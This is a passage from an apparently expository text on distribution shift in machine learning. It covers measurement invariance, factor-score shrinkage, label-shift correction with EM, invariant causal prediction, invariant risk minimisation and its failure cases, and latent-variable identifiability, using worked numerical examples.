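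Culpepper and colleagues also checked how much of the difference in prediction rules came from noise in the test scores. At the 5% level, the ordinary regressions had significantly different intercepts in 153 of 247 Black–White comparisons. After a correction for the noise, about a quarter of the significant differences were no longer significant (41 of 153 in the Black–White comparisons and 27 of 109 in the Hispanic–White comparisons). But the average difference barely changed. For Black and White students it fell from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points, so noise in the predictors explains only a small part of the gap.

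The gaps were also more common where the mathematics test failed the invariance check. In the Black–White comparisons, 66% of the cohorts that failed had significantly different intercepts, compared with 34% of the others. Differences in college size could produce this pattern even if measurement bias did not cause the gaps, because larger colleges have more data and so would produce more significant results of both kinds. Also, in the simple model above, bias that makes a test harder for the lower-scoring group shrinks the gap between the prediction rules. The study therefore shows that real admission tests can violate both kinds of invariance, but it is not a clean test of Millsap's theorem, which concerns groups that share the same measurement model.

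### Invariant questions, non-invariant scores

A model that infers latent variables has the same problem when it predicts from the estimated z instead of x, because the estimate is a function of x and inherits its noise.

Lai and Tse (2024), in *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?*, demonstrate this with simulated data. Two groups answer three questions that have the same loadings, intercepts and noise in both groups. The latent variable z has mean 0 and variance 1.6 in the first group, and mean 0.8 and variance 0.4 in the second. Lai and Tse fit the correct model, which recovers these values well, and then use the popular regression method to compute a *factor score* for each person, an estimate of that person's z. Someone with a true z of −0.5 gets an expected score of −0.45 in the first group and −0.1 in the second.

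The reason is shrinkage. The regression method computes the expected value of z given the person's answers, and it uses the latent distribution of the person's own group. With mean μ and variance ψ in the group, the expected score of someone whose true value is z is

(1 − w)μ + wz,  where w = ψ / (ψ + v).

Here v is the noise variance of the best weighted combination of the three answers. It equals 1/Σ(λ_j²/θ_j), where λ_j is the loading of question j and θ_j is its noise variance. In this example, v is 0.18. The weight w has the same form as the slope in the admission example, and is 1.6/1.78 = 0.90 in the first group and 0.4/0.58 = 0.69 in the second. The second group's scores therefore move further towards their group mean, which is higher than the first group's.

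*Bartlett scores* leave out the shrinkage. They set w to 1, so the expected score is z itself in both groups. Another remedy, which Lai and Tse recommend when the questions are invariant, is to keep the shrinkage but use the same latent distribution for everyone. They choose a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. For a person with z = −0.5, the three methods give these expected scores:

| Scoring method | Group 1 | Group 2 |
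|---|---|---|
| Regression, with each group's own latent distribution | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Bartlett | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Regression, with a common latent distribution | −0.35 | −0.35 |

Both remedies have drawbacks. Bartlett scores are less accurate for individuals. In the second group, their mean squared error is 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the group's own regression scores. A common distribution distorts the comparison between groups. In the simulated data, the estimated difference in means is 0.64, when the true difference is 0.8. A common distribution also does not make the scores invariant if the loadings or noise variances differ between groups, although differences in the questions' intercepts are not a problem once the model accounts for them.

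People from different groups with the same total score can also have different expected values of z, even when the test's loadings and intercepts are equal across groups. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that a practitioner who wants to expect the same z from the same score also needs the groups to have equal latent means and equal test reliability (the share of the variance in scores that comes from z). If the reference group has mean 0, the other group has mean κ and the reliability is ω in both, the expected values of z at the same score differ by κ(1 − ω).

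Sočan's real example is a ten-question resilience scale given to two educational groups. The questions passed the usual invariance checks. The more educated group's mean was 0.34 standard deviations higher, and reliability was 0.79 in that group and 0.84 in the other. At the less educated group's average score, the formula gives a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations, which few practitioners would worry about. The size of the gap depends on the noise and on how far apart the groups are.

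The same choice arises with an *encoder*, a neural network that turns an observation x into an estimate of z. If we train one encoder on pooled domains without the domain as an input, it will shrink its estimates towards the pooled latent distribution, which amounts to Lai and Tse's common distribution. The same x gets the same estimate in every domain, but the relation between that estimate and the label varies. In the admission example, the pooled estimate is 0.71x. The best prediction of y is 0.7 times this estimate in the first domain and 1.12 times in the second.

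An encoder that also uses the domain's latent distribution would return 0.5x in the first domain and 0.8x in the second. The best prediction of y then equals the estimate in both domains, so the relation between the estimate and the label is stable. But students with the same ability in different domains get different estimates on average, as in Lai and Tse's simulation. The encoder also needs a new domain's latent distribution before it can be used there.

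Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, note that most methods for domain adaptation and generalisation share an encoder across domains. This assumes that the same x supports the same conclusions about z in every domain, which they call *inference invariance*. One of their counterexamples is a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5. How it should be read depends on how often each digit occurs in the domain, even if people write them the same way everywhere.

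### When the measurement is nearly exact

The conflict disappears if x determines z. Suppose x = g(z) for an invertible function g, without noise. Then only one latent state could have produced a given x, and

p^e(y|x) = p(y | z = g⁻¹(x)).

When the measurement function is invertible and noise-free, the prediction rule does not depend on the latent distribution, so it is the same in every domain as long as p(y|z) is stable. Millsap's problem therefore does not arise in theories that assume such a function. Examples are the work on gene perturbations by von Kügelgen and colleagues and the method of Teshima and colleagues for domains with few labels. In these theories, measurement invariance and predictive invariance are compatible, even when the latent distributions are very different.

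With a little noise, the conflict is small. In the admission example, where Var(z) is 1 in the old domain and 4 in the new one, the effect of the noise variance is as follows:

| Noise variance of x | Slope in old domain | Slope in new domain | Squared error added by the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.0002 |

Once the noise is small, dividing its variance by ten divides the added error by nearly a hundred. Liu and colleagues prove a more general bound for nonlinear measurement functions. To leading order, the added error is at most the product of the squared noise variance, a measure of how much the latent distributions differ, and constants that depend on the steepness of the functions involved. For the domains in the table, the formula gives 2.25 times the squared noise variance. With a noise variance of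 0.1, that is 0.0225, close to the actual added error of 0.018.

Many measurements of the same latent variable help in the same way, because their independent errors tend to cancel. Ting found that the problem was milder in networks given 10 or 30 inputs driven by one latent variable than in networks given 3. This is a reason to expect less trouble with images, where an object affects thousands of pixels, than with a ten-question survey.

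But low noise is not enough if different latent states produce the same x. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Schröder's stairs, a drawing of a staircase that can be seen as viewed from above or from below. Even a perfectly sharp drawing does not show which surface is nearer. Similarly, even perfectly sharp images cannot distinguish the two forms of a disease that produce identical X-rays.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

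Where the conflict remains, we can also use the measurement model to correct for it. The correction is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive test multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 at both clinics. At clinic A the odds before the test are 1 to 1, so they become 4.5, a probability of 0.82. At clinic B they are 1 to 9, so they become 0.5, a probability of 0.33.

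If the old domain has only supplied a model of p(y|x), one can still replace the old prevalence with the new one. Under label shift, where p(x|y) is stable,

p*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) p*(y)/p(y).

The results have to be rescaled to sum to one. This *prior correction* is the earlier reweighting formula for hidden subgroups, with the label in place of the subgroup. It works only if the old model's probabilities are accurate for the old domain. An overconfident model will still be overconfident after the correction.

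Clinic B can correct its prediction using the 10% prevalence it estimated from its unlabelled results. With 1,000 patients, this estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which makes the prediction uncertain too. A patient who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.22 if the true prevalence is 6%, two standard errors below the estimate, and 0.42 if it is 14%, two above. The corrected prediction is therefore rough, but the uncorrected 0.82 is far above this range.

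The same calculation works for any number of classes. Suppose we run an existing classifier on labelled data from the old domain and record how often it predicts class i when the true class is j. Call this share C_ij. If π_j is the unknown share of class j in the new domain, the classifier will predict class i there with frequency

q_i = Σ_j C_ij π_j.

We observe q_i without labels, so we can solve these equations for the class shares if the matrix C is invertible. Lipton and colleagues use this method with a classifier in place of the medical test. The classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated. However, if it often confuses two classes, small errors in q_i cause large errors in the estimated shares of those classes.

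Some methods skip this step and train a representation whose overall distribution is the same in both domains, in the hope that a classifier built on it will work in both. This fails when the label distributions differ. Suppose X-rays showed perfectly who had the disease, and prevalence were still 50% in clinic A and 10% in clinic B. If the representation has the same distribution in both clinics, any classifier that uses it will flag the same share of patients in each. Its error rates in the two clinics must then add up to at least 40 percentage points, even though a classifier without this constraint could make no errors.

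In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) prove a general form of this conflict. If label distributions differ between domains and no class's distribution is a combination of the others', a representation's distribution cannot match across domains both overall and within each class. They recommend matching the distributions within classes and reweighting the labels, and they argue that the reweighting is both necessary and sufficient. Matching within classes is a form of measurement invariance for the representation, with the label in place of z, so it makes sense that the prior still needs correcting.

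The correction depends on choosing the right latent variable. If the disease varies in severity, the test may respond to severity the same way in both clinics but still have a different sensitivity in each. Suppose it detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. At a specialist clinic where 80% of cases are severe, the sensitivity is 0.90. At a general practice where 20% are severe, it is 0.75. With a specificity of 0.8 and a true prevalence of 10%, 25.5% of the practice's tests will be positive. Anyone who assumes the specialist clinic's sensitivity will estimate a prevalence of about 8%.

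Borsboom and colleagues analyse the continuous version, in which people count as positive cases if their latent value exceeds a cutoff. If the groups have equal latent variances, the test has higher sensitivity and lower specificity in the group with the higher mean, even though it satisfies measurement invariance. Heesen and Romeijn (2022) later corrected and generalised these results in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*. The clinics should therefore estimate the distribution of severity, if the data permit, and not only the share of patients who are ill.

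### Re-estimating the latent distribution

For a richer latent variable, the usual tool is *expectation-maximisation*, or EM. It alternates between two steps, and here it keeps p(x|z) fixed at the values from the old domains:

1. Use the current guess of p*(z) and Bayes' rule to compute, for each new observation, the probability of every latent state.
2. Average these probabilities over all the new observations. The averages are the next guess of p*(z).

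To estimate clinic B's prevalence with EM, we can start from clinic A's prevalence of 0.5. A positive result then means disease with probability 0.82, and a negative one with probability 0.11. Since 27% of the results are positive, the average probability of disease is 0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.11 = 0.30, which becomes the new prevalence estimate. Repeating the two steps gives 0.22, 0.17 and 0.15, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.10, in agreement with the direct calculation. Unlike the direct formula, EM always gives estimates between 0 and 1. In about one in twenty samples of 100 patients, fewer than 20% of the tests would be positive, and the direct formula would give a negative prevalence.

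Each EM step increases the likelihood of the new data or leaves it unchanged. Because the measurement model is fixed, only the shares of the latent states vary, and the likelihood has no inferior local maxima where EM could get stuck. Several mixtures of states may still fit equally well if they produce the same distribution of measurements. If we also let EM change p(x|z), it might fit a change in the patient population as a change in the test.

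In the admission example, we can calculate the new slope directly, without iteration. The unlabelled test scores in the new domain have a variance of 5. Subtracting the known noise variance of 1 leaves Var(z) = 4, so the new slope is 4/5 = 0.8. With 1,000 students, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.2, and the slope is accurate to about 0.01. This calculation uses no grades from the new domain, but it assumes that the noise variance has not changed, because a more variable population and a noisier test would both increase the variance of x.

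Liu and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. Their model has one latent variable for what determines the label, such as the shape of an object, and another for other features of the image, such as the background. The two may be correlated in training, for example if desks mostly appear in offices. For a new domain, the method keeps the networks that describe p(x|z) and p(y|z), and fits a new joint distribution of the latent variables to unlabelled images from that domain. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions are exact if the model correctly separated the two latent variables in training and fits the new images perfectly. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the proof assumes unlimited data.

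If no images from the new domain are available, a suggested cautious guess is that each latent variable keeps its training distribution but the two are independent. The model's predictions then no longer rely on desks tending to be in offices.

The clearest test uses handwritten zeros and ones. In the training images, the zeros were shifted about five pixels to one side and the ones about five pixels to the other, so position predicted the digit. On centred digits, an ordinarily trained network got 43% right, which is worse than guessing. The latent-variable model got 81% without any adjustment, 83% with the assumption of independence, and 98% after re-estimating the latent distribution. When the new digits had random positions instead, the network got 48% and the three versions of the latent-variable model got 62%, 62% and 72%, in the same order.

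The gains from re-estimation were much smaller on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8% when paintings were the new domain, and from 84.4% to 84.7% when cartoons were. Gains this small would be expected if a picture of a dog leaves little doubt that it shows a dog, because a better prior then has little to correct. But the fitted latent distribution may also have described the new images poorly, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

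## Searching for features with a stable relation to the label

Re-estimating a latent distribution requires data from the new domain and a good model of the measurement. The better-known alternative requires neither. Its training goal is predictive invariance, so it looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all the training domains and discards the rest. It then applies the resulting rule unchanged in the new domain.

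The usual illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in the desert. The classifier can learn to recognise landscapes, and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, comparing the countries reveals that the relation between grass and cows varies, while the relation between an animal's shape and its species does not. Ordinary training pools the data from the two countries and so discards this information.

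### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. Given all its direct causes, y has the same distribution in every domain, as long as no change of domain acts on y itself. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, uses this fact in reverse to look for the causes:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether a single regression fits all the domains, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
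2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the features that all of these subsets have in common.

One version of the test fits a linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every domain. Peters and colleagues illustrate it with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more with knockouts than without, so the empty subset fails. But at any given activity of a second gene, the first gene behaved about the same with and without knockouts, so the subset containing only the second gene passes.

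If the test has a 5% error rate, the procedure returns only direct causes of y with a probability of at least 95%. The true set of direct causes fails the test at most 5% of the time, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets can contain only its members. This guarantee holds for any collection of domains in which the mechanism of y stays the same, but the intersection may be empty. With only one domain it nearly always is, because the empty subset passes.

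A four-feature example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows what this caution costs. Let x_1 and x_2 be causes of a disease and x_3 and x_4 its symptoms, with

y = x_1 + x_2 + noise,  x_3 = y + noise,  x_4 = y + noise,

where all the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Suppose the two training domains differ only in the average of x_1. Every subset that includes x_1 passes the test, because the regression accounts for the change, and every subset without x_1 fails. That leaves eight of the sixteen subsets, and x_1 is the only feature they share. The procedure correctly identifies x_1 as a cause but does not find x_2. If the average of x_2 then changes in a new domain, a rule that uses x_1 alone can be wrong by any amount.

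Peters and colleagues designed the method to discover causes. A short list of reliable causes is a good result for that purpose but may not be for prediction. More varied domains help. In linear models with Gaussian noise, the method finds all the direct causes, given enough data, if for each feature there is a domain with an intervention on that feature alone. The number of subsets is also a problem, since 30 features have over a billion. Limiting the size of the subsets or selecting promising features in advance reduces this number.

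Hidden variables that affect both y and its causes invalidate the basic test. For some of these cases, Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test that requires the errors to have the same distribution in every domain, but not to be independent of the features. This test is much harder to compute because ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients.

### Invariant risk minimisation

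Choosing among given variables makes little sense for images, where no single pixel means the same thing from one picture to the next. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the features as well. In *invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, a representation Φ turns the input x into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With R^e for the average error in domain e, the problem is to

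minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the constraint that, in every training domain, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that the average y at given feature values is the same in every domain where those values occur. Only the average has to match, so y can be noisier in some domains than in others. The basic version of invariant causal prediction does not allow this difference in noise.

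Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a chain x_1 → y → x_2, in which x_1 and the noise in y both have variance σ² and the noise in x_2 has variance 1. Regressing y on its cause x_1 gives a slope of 1 whatever σ² is, but regressing y on its effect x_2 gives a slope of σ²/(σ² + ½), for the same reason as in the admission example. The slope on x_2 is 0.95 in a training domain with σ² = 10 and 0.98 in one with σ² = 20, but only 0.5 in a new domain with σ² = 0.5. Only x_1 satisfies the constraint exactly, although the two training slopes on x_2 are so close that telling them apart would take a lot of data.

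Solving the constrained problem directly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version lets Φ output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a fixed number w = 1, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in domain e. The penalty is zero if such scaling would not reduce the error in any domain. The weight of the penalty relative to the error is λ.

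### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip the label at random in 25% of cases. They colour each digit red or green according to the resulting label, but reverse the colour in 20% of cases in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. A network that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% of the time in the test domain. Using only shape, it can be right at most 75% of the time in any of the three domains.

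| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape only | 75% | 75% |

IRM made little use of the colour, although nobody had specified which feature was unreliable. Several later papers reused the design. One of them, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), lists 30,000 images in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain.

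The design suits the method in two ways. First, *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that each picture contains exactly the same information as the digit's shape and colour together. There is no measurement noise, so a shared measurement model cannot conflict with a shared prediction rule. Second, the shapes and labels have the same distribution in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match the distribution of features within each class could therefore, in principle, do just as well. Matching within classes is a form of measurement invariance, so the experiment is evidence that IRM can beat ordinary training, but not that predictive invariance is a better principle than measurement invariance.

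IRM's performance also depends on how the digits are coloured. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on digits where each label had two colours of its own, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one training domain and 40 to 60 in the other. With the original code, IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a network given grey digits worked perfectly.

### From the training domains to a new one

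Arjovsky and colleagues argue in two steps that IRM should work in new domains. The first is that if a rule has low error in training and is invariant across all domains, including unseen ones, it will have low error everywhere. The second step is to show that a rule that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across all the others.

An invariant rule remains the best one based on its features in a new domain, but its error rises if y is noisier there. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore assume a limit on this noise.

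For the second step they have a theorem about linear models. The label is a linear function of a latent variable z_1, plus noise. The d observed features are a linear mixture of z_1 and a second latent variable z_2, whose relation to y can change from one domain to the next. The theorem assumes that some linear function of x recovers z_1 exactly. If the representation keeps r independent combinations of the features, invariance across the training domains then implies invariance across all domains, provided that there are more than

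d − r + d/r

training domains and that they differ enough from one another. For ten features, this means more than 19 domains if r is 1 and more than 7 if r is 5. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, so no theorem explains why the network with the coloured digits managed with two domains.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that, in a linear model with no more training domains than unstable features, a representation can satisfy the invariance constraint while relying on the unstable features.

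In the four-feature disease example, the training domains differ only in the average of x_1, so the regression of y on all four features is the same in both, and no other regression has a lower error. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM would therefore choose this regression, which includes the symptoms. If the symptom x_3 shifts in a new domain, for example because it looks different on darker skin, the predictions will be inaccurate. We cannot detect this problem from the training data, because x_3 behaves the same way in both training domains. The argument for a shared measurement model has the same gap, as the example of five hospitals with one make of scanner showed.

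Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), describes the whole field as a search for assumptions that are weak enough for real problems to satisfy at least approximately, but strong enough to be useful in practice.

### A penalty that misses the invariance

Even with enough domains, the practical penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. It only checks whether rescaling all the predictions would help, and a rule can pass this check while being overconfident about some inputs and underconfident about others. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that the penalty could be zero for rules that are not invariant, but left open whether the rest of the objective would always exclude them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) examined this weakness. The penalty failed most clearly in some of the paper's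 experiments with coloured digits, which reversed the roles so that colour rather than shape had the stable relation to the label.

A version with two yes-or-no features is small enough to work out by hand. The label is +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the new domain. The two features are independent given the label. With squared error, the best rule using only shape predicts +0.8 or −0.8.

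A second rule uses both shape and colour. Its prediction always has the sign indicated by the shape, with size 0.956 when the colour agrees with the shape and 0.294 when it does not. Rescaling these predictions would not reduce the error in either training domain, so the penalty is exactly zero. But the rule is not invariant, because when shape and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.95 in the first training domain, 0.93 in the second and 0 in the new domain.

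| Rule | Squared error, first training domain | Second training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shape and colour, zero penalty | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

For every λ, the second rule scores better than the first on the penalised objective, because both have zero penalty and the second has a lower training error. But the second rule does worse in the new domain than a rule learned by ordinary training. The original constraint would have excluded the second rule, because the best prediction for each combination of shape and colour differs between the training domains.

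### When the stable features already determine the label

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) object to the invariance constraint itself. In most collections of labelled animal photographs, the animal's shape determines the label and the background adds no information. Invariance helps little in this case, although the case might seem easy.

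Suppose x_1 is 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and x_2 is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts "cow" if the weighted sum is at least half the sum of the weights. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. A cow on sand scores 1 and a camel on grass scores 0.5, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any training domain, however common grass is there. No other classifier could do better in any of these domains, so the constraint holds. But the classifier still uses the background. If a new domain has much greener grass, say x_2 = 3, a camel on it scores 1.5 and is misclassified as a cow. Adding more training domains of the same kind, even infinitely many, would not help.

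Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear classification both ordinary training and IRM can fail in this way when the background takes values absent from training. If the *stable* features take new values and the classes were clearly separated in training, no method can guarantee success, because of the tilted boundaries described earlier. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem needs no condition on the range of the features because it concerns linear regression.

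Ahuja and colleagues' remedy is an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations that carry as little information as possible. In the example, suppose the background matches the animal 90% of the time and both animals are equally common. Shape alone then carries 1 bit of information, and adding the background raises this to about 1.47 bits. Both representations allow perfect classification, so the bottleneck selects shape alone. In practice, they penalise the variance of the network's output, since a small variance limits how much information the output can carry.

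Compression cannot replace invariance, however. An unstable feature may be simpler than the stable ones and also more accurate in training, and then the bottleneck favours it. This is the situation in the original coloured digits, where the colour contains information about the flipped labels that the shape does not. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduced a variant in which p(y|x) is the same in every domain, and in this variant colour adds nothing to shape. Ahuja and colleagues tried all the combinations on both:

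| Method | Original digits | Variant where colour adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 60.3% |
| Ordinary training with bottleneck | 50.2% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| IRM with bottleneck | 67.7% | 71.8% |

The combination did well on both, which is useful because we rarely know which case a real dataset belongs to. On two sets of photographs, however, the bottleneck worked better without the IRM penalty. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the combined method also has the weaknesses of that penalty.

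### If every feature is a noisy effect

All these methods require some informative feature, or combination of features, with a stable relation to the label. Generally, none exists if all the observed features are noisy effects of a latent cause whose distribution shifts.

Take the admission example with ten tests instead of one, each with its own independent noise of variance 1. The average of k scores has noise variance 1/k, so the best slope for predicting the later grade y from it is

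Var(z) / (Var(z) + 1/k).

This slope depends on Var(z) for every k. Weighting the tests differently does not remove the dependence, because any weighted sum that is informative about z also contains noise. Invariant causal prediction obtains stability by discarding features, but here that makes the slopes differ more between domains. In the two earlier domains, where Var(z) is 1 and 4, the slopes are 0.91 and 0.98 with all ten tests, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 with one.

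The ten tests might still look stable in real data. If each domain has 500 students, the difference between 0.91 and 0.98 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so a test of invariance would usually miss it. With 5,000 students in each domain, the difference is more than four standard errors. With 500, most sets of nine tests would also pass the invariance test, so invariant causal prediction would tend to return an empty intersection. That is the right answer to which test scores cause grades, but it leaves no features to predict with. A latent-variable model would keep all ten tests and re-estimate Var(z) in the new domain.

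Searching for stable features is better than fitting a latent-variable model if the causes of y are among the features and are measured well. Age affects the risk of heart disease, and hospitals record age almost without error. If age and the other recorded causes affect the risk in the same way everywhere, the same prediction rule works everywhere, and a latent-variable model would only add assumptions that could be wrong. The quality of the measurement matters as much as the direction of causation. Smoking causes lung cancer, but the number of cigarettes that patients report is a noisy effect of how much they smoke. Patients in two countries who report the same number can therefore have different risks, even if smoking is equally harmful in both.

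For images, the stability of p(y|x) can depend on where the labels come from, which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss in a dialogue between two fictional students. When people label photographs by looking at them, the picture causes the label. If the labellers nearly always agree and follow the same rules in every domain, p(y|x) is stable and ordinary training has a good chance of success. When the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the tumour causes both, and p(y|x) may well change between domains.

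The few-shot method of Teshima and colleagues assumes that domains share a function that produces the inputs and label together from latent components. When the distribution of those components changes, the relation between y and every subset of the features can change too, so there may be no subset with a stable relation for invariant causal prediction to find. The function can still be reused, but this requires more information about the new domain than using stable features would.

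### Partial invariance

Requiring a rule to withstand every possible shift can also waste information. In the disease example, suppose the averages of x_1, x_2 and x_3 all rise by t in the new domain, while the mechanism of the symptom x_4 stays the same. The expected squared errors of rules trained in the old domains are then:

| Features used | Squared error in the new domain |
|---|---|
| x_1 (the result of invariant causal prediction) | 2 + t² |
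| x_1, x_2 (all the causes) | 1 |
| x_1, x_2, x_4 (the causes and the stable symptom) | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using only the causes is safe but discards x_4, a good symptom. Someone who knew the causal graph and which mechanisms had shifted could keep x_4 and halve the error. Kostin and colleagues trace this idea to earlier work on the *stable blanket*. When there are no hidden common causes, the stable blanket consists of every feature except the effects of y whose mechanisms have shifted and anything downstream of those effects. If t is below about 1.22, even the unstable symptom is worth keeping, because its information outweighs its bias. *Anchor regression* and related methods are meant for such cases. They assume the shifts are limited in size and give up some invariance to gain accuracy.

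Knowing that a shift is sparse is not enough to determine which features to use. Kostin and colleagues prove that in some linear models, even when only one mechanism shifts and the whole causal graph is known, more than half of all feature subsets could be the best one, depending on the form of the shift. With ten features, that is at least 513 of the 1,024 subsets. Choosing among them then requires information from the new domain.

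### Choosing with a few labelled examples

Kostin and colleagues' main results concern how much information this takes. They consider linear regression with plenty of data from the old domains and n labelled examples from the new one. Partial causal knowledge, or a test of invariance across the old domains, supplies M candidate subsets of features. Each candidate comes with a rule trained on the old data. They ask whether n examples are enough to benefit from the best candidate.

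The answer depends on the *risk margin*, the difference between a candidate's expected error in the new domain and that of the best candidate. If the best candidate is close to optimal, the examples are enough to exclude the others when every margin is larger than a constant times

log(M)/n.

The usual way to choose is to compare the candidates' average errors on the n examples. The general guarantee for this method has an error term of order √(log(M)/n), which shrinks much more slowly than log(M)/n. With 512 candidates and a margin of 0.1, log(M)/n falls to the margin at about 62 examples, while its square root does so at about 624. These example counts leave out the constants, so only their ratio is meaningful.

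To reach the faster rate, Kostin and colleagues split the new examples into two halves. On the first half, they train a model from scratch and drop every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If no candidate is left, they use the new model, so the old data cannot do much harm. On the second half, they combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, drop those that are far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

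Training from scratch with d features takes on the order of d/ε examples to get within ε of the best possible error. With large margins and a good candidate, it takes a number proportional to d, apart from a logarithmic factor, and this number does not grow as ε shrinks. The guarantee also assumes that the data are bounded and that the old domains' features are not too different from the new domain's.

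A lower bound shows that the dependence on the margin is unavoidable, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from the old domains. If n is below a constant divided by the margin, every method has, in some cases, at least a fixed probability of exceeding the best possible error by an eighth of the margin or more. This matches the upper bound for two candidates. Whether the factor log(M) is necessary for longer lists remains open.

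Small margins do limited harm, because choosing the second-best candidate then adds little error. In the disease example, the choice between all four features and the stable three is hardest when t is near 1.22, where both have the same error. When t is 3, the margin is 0.83 and a handful of examples is informative. In simulations with eight labelled examples, the method mostly found the better rule for both small and large shifts. With four, it did noticeably worse for medium shifts. A large shift therefore makes causal knowledge more valuable and failed candidates easier to recognise.

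Kostin and colleagues also tested the method on a *light tunnel*, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors, whose causal structure is known. They predicted one sensor reading from other variables, using three old domains with 10,000 measurements each. They created the new domain by changing one component of the tunnel. Across 50 runs, the model trained on the pooled old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and the intersection from invariant causal prediction. The new method had low errors with few labelled examples, and with more it also beat the simple comparison of average errors. The two constants that determine which candidates are dropped were a practical choice and may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

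The light tunnel is a favourable case, because the tests of invariance produced a usable list of candidates. In a second experiment, on the activity of ten genes in human cells, invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of the nine predictor genes, so Kostin and colleagues had to use all 512 as candidates. They attribute the rejections to the many unobserved variables that affect the genes. A shifting latent cause would have this effect, but so would nonlinear relations between the genes, and we cannot tell from the rejections alone which is responsible.

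## When data from several domains determine the latent variables

A latent-variable model can use features that a search for stable relations would discard, but only if the data determine enough about the unobserved variables z. If two versions of a model imply the same distribution of x in every training domain, no amount of data from those domains can distinguish them. An *identifiability* theorem states which versions remain possible.

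Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define it through the encoder. Since x comes from the true z, the encoder's estimate is some transformation of z. The encoder identifies z up to a class of transformations if this one belongs to the class. Their example is an electrical circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

| Remaining ambiguity | What the encoder might return |
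|---|---|
| Order, sign and scale | 2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V, in any order |
| A separate curve for each variable | tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V, in any order |
| Linear mixing, including rotation | Four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V |
| Any invertible change | Any recoding that loses no information |

Ambiguity about the order, sign and scale of the latent variables is mostly harmless, since someone can name the variables and choose units afterwards. Mixing is a bigger problem because each output can combine several latent variables, so no single output corresponds to a variable such as temperature.

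### Two factors and two domains

Suppose students have a verbal ability z_1 and a numerical ability z_2, and take tests that draw on both:

x_1 = 2z_1 + z_2 + ε_1,  x_2 = z_1 + 2z_2 + ε_2.

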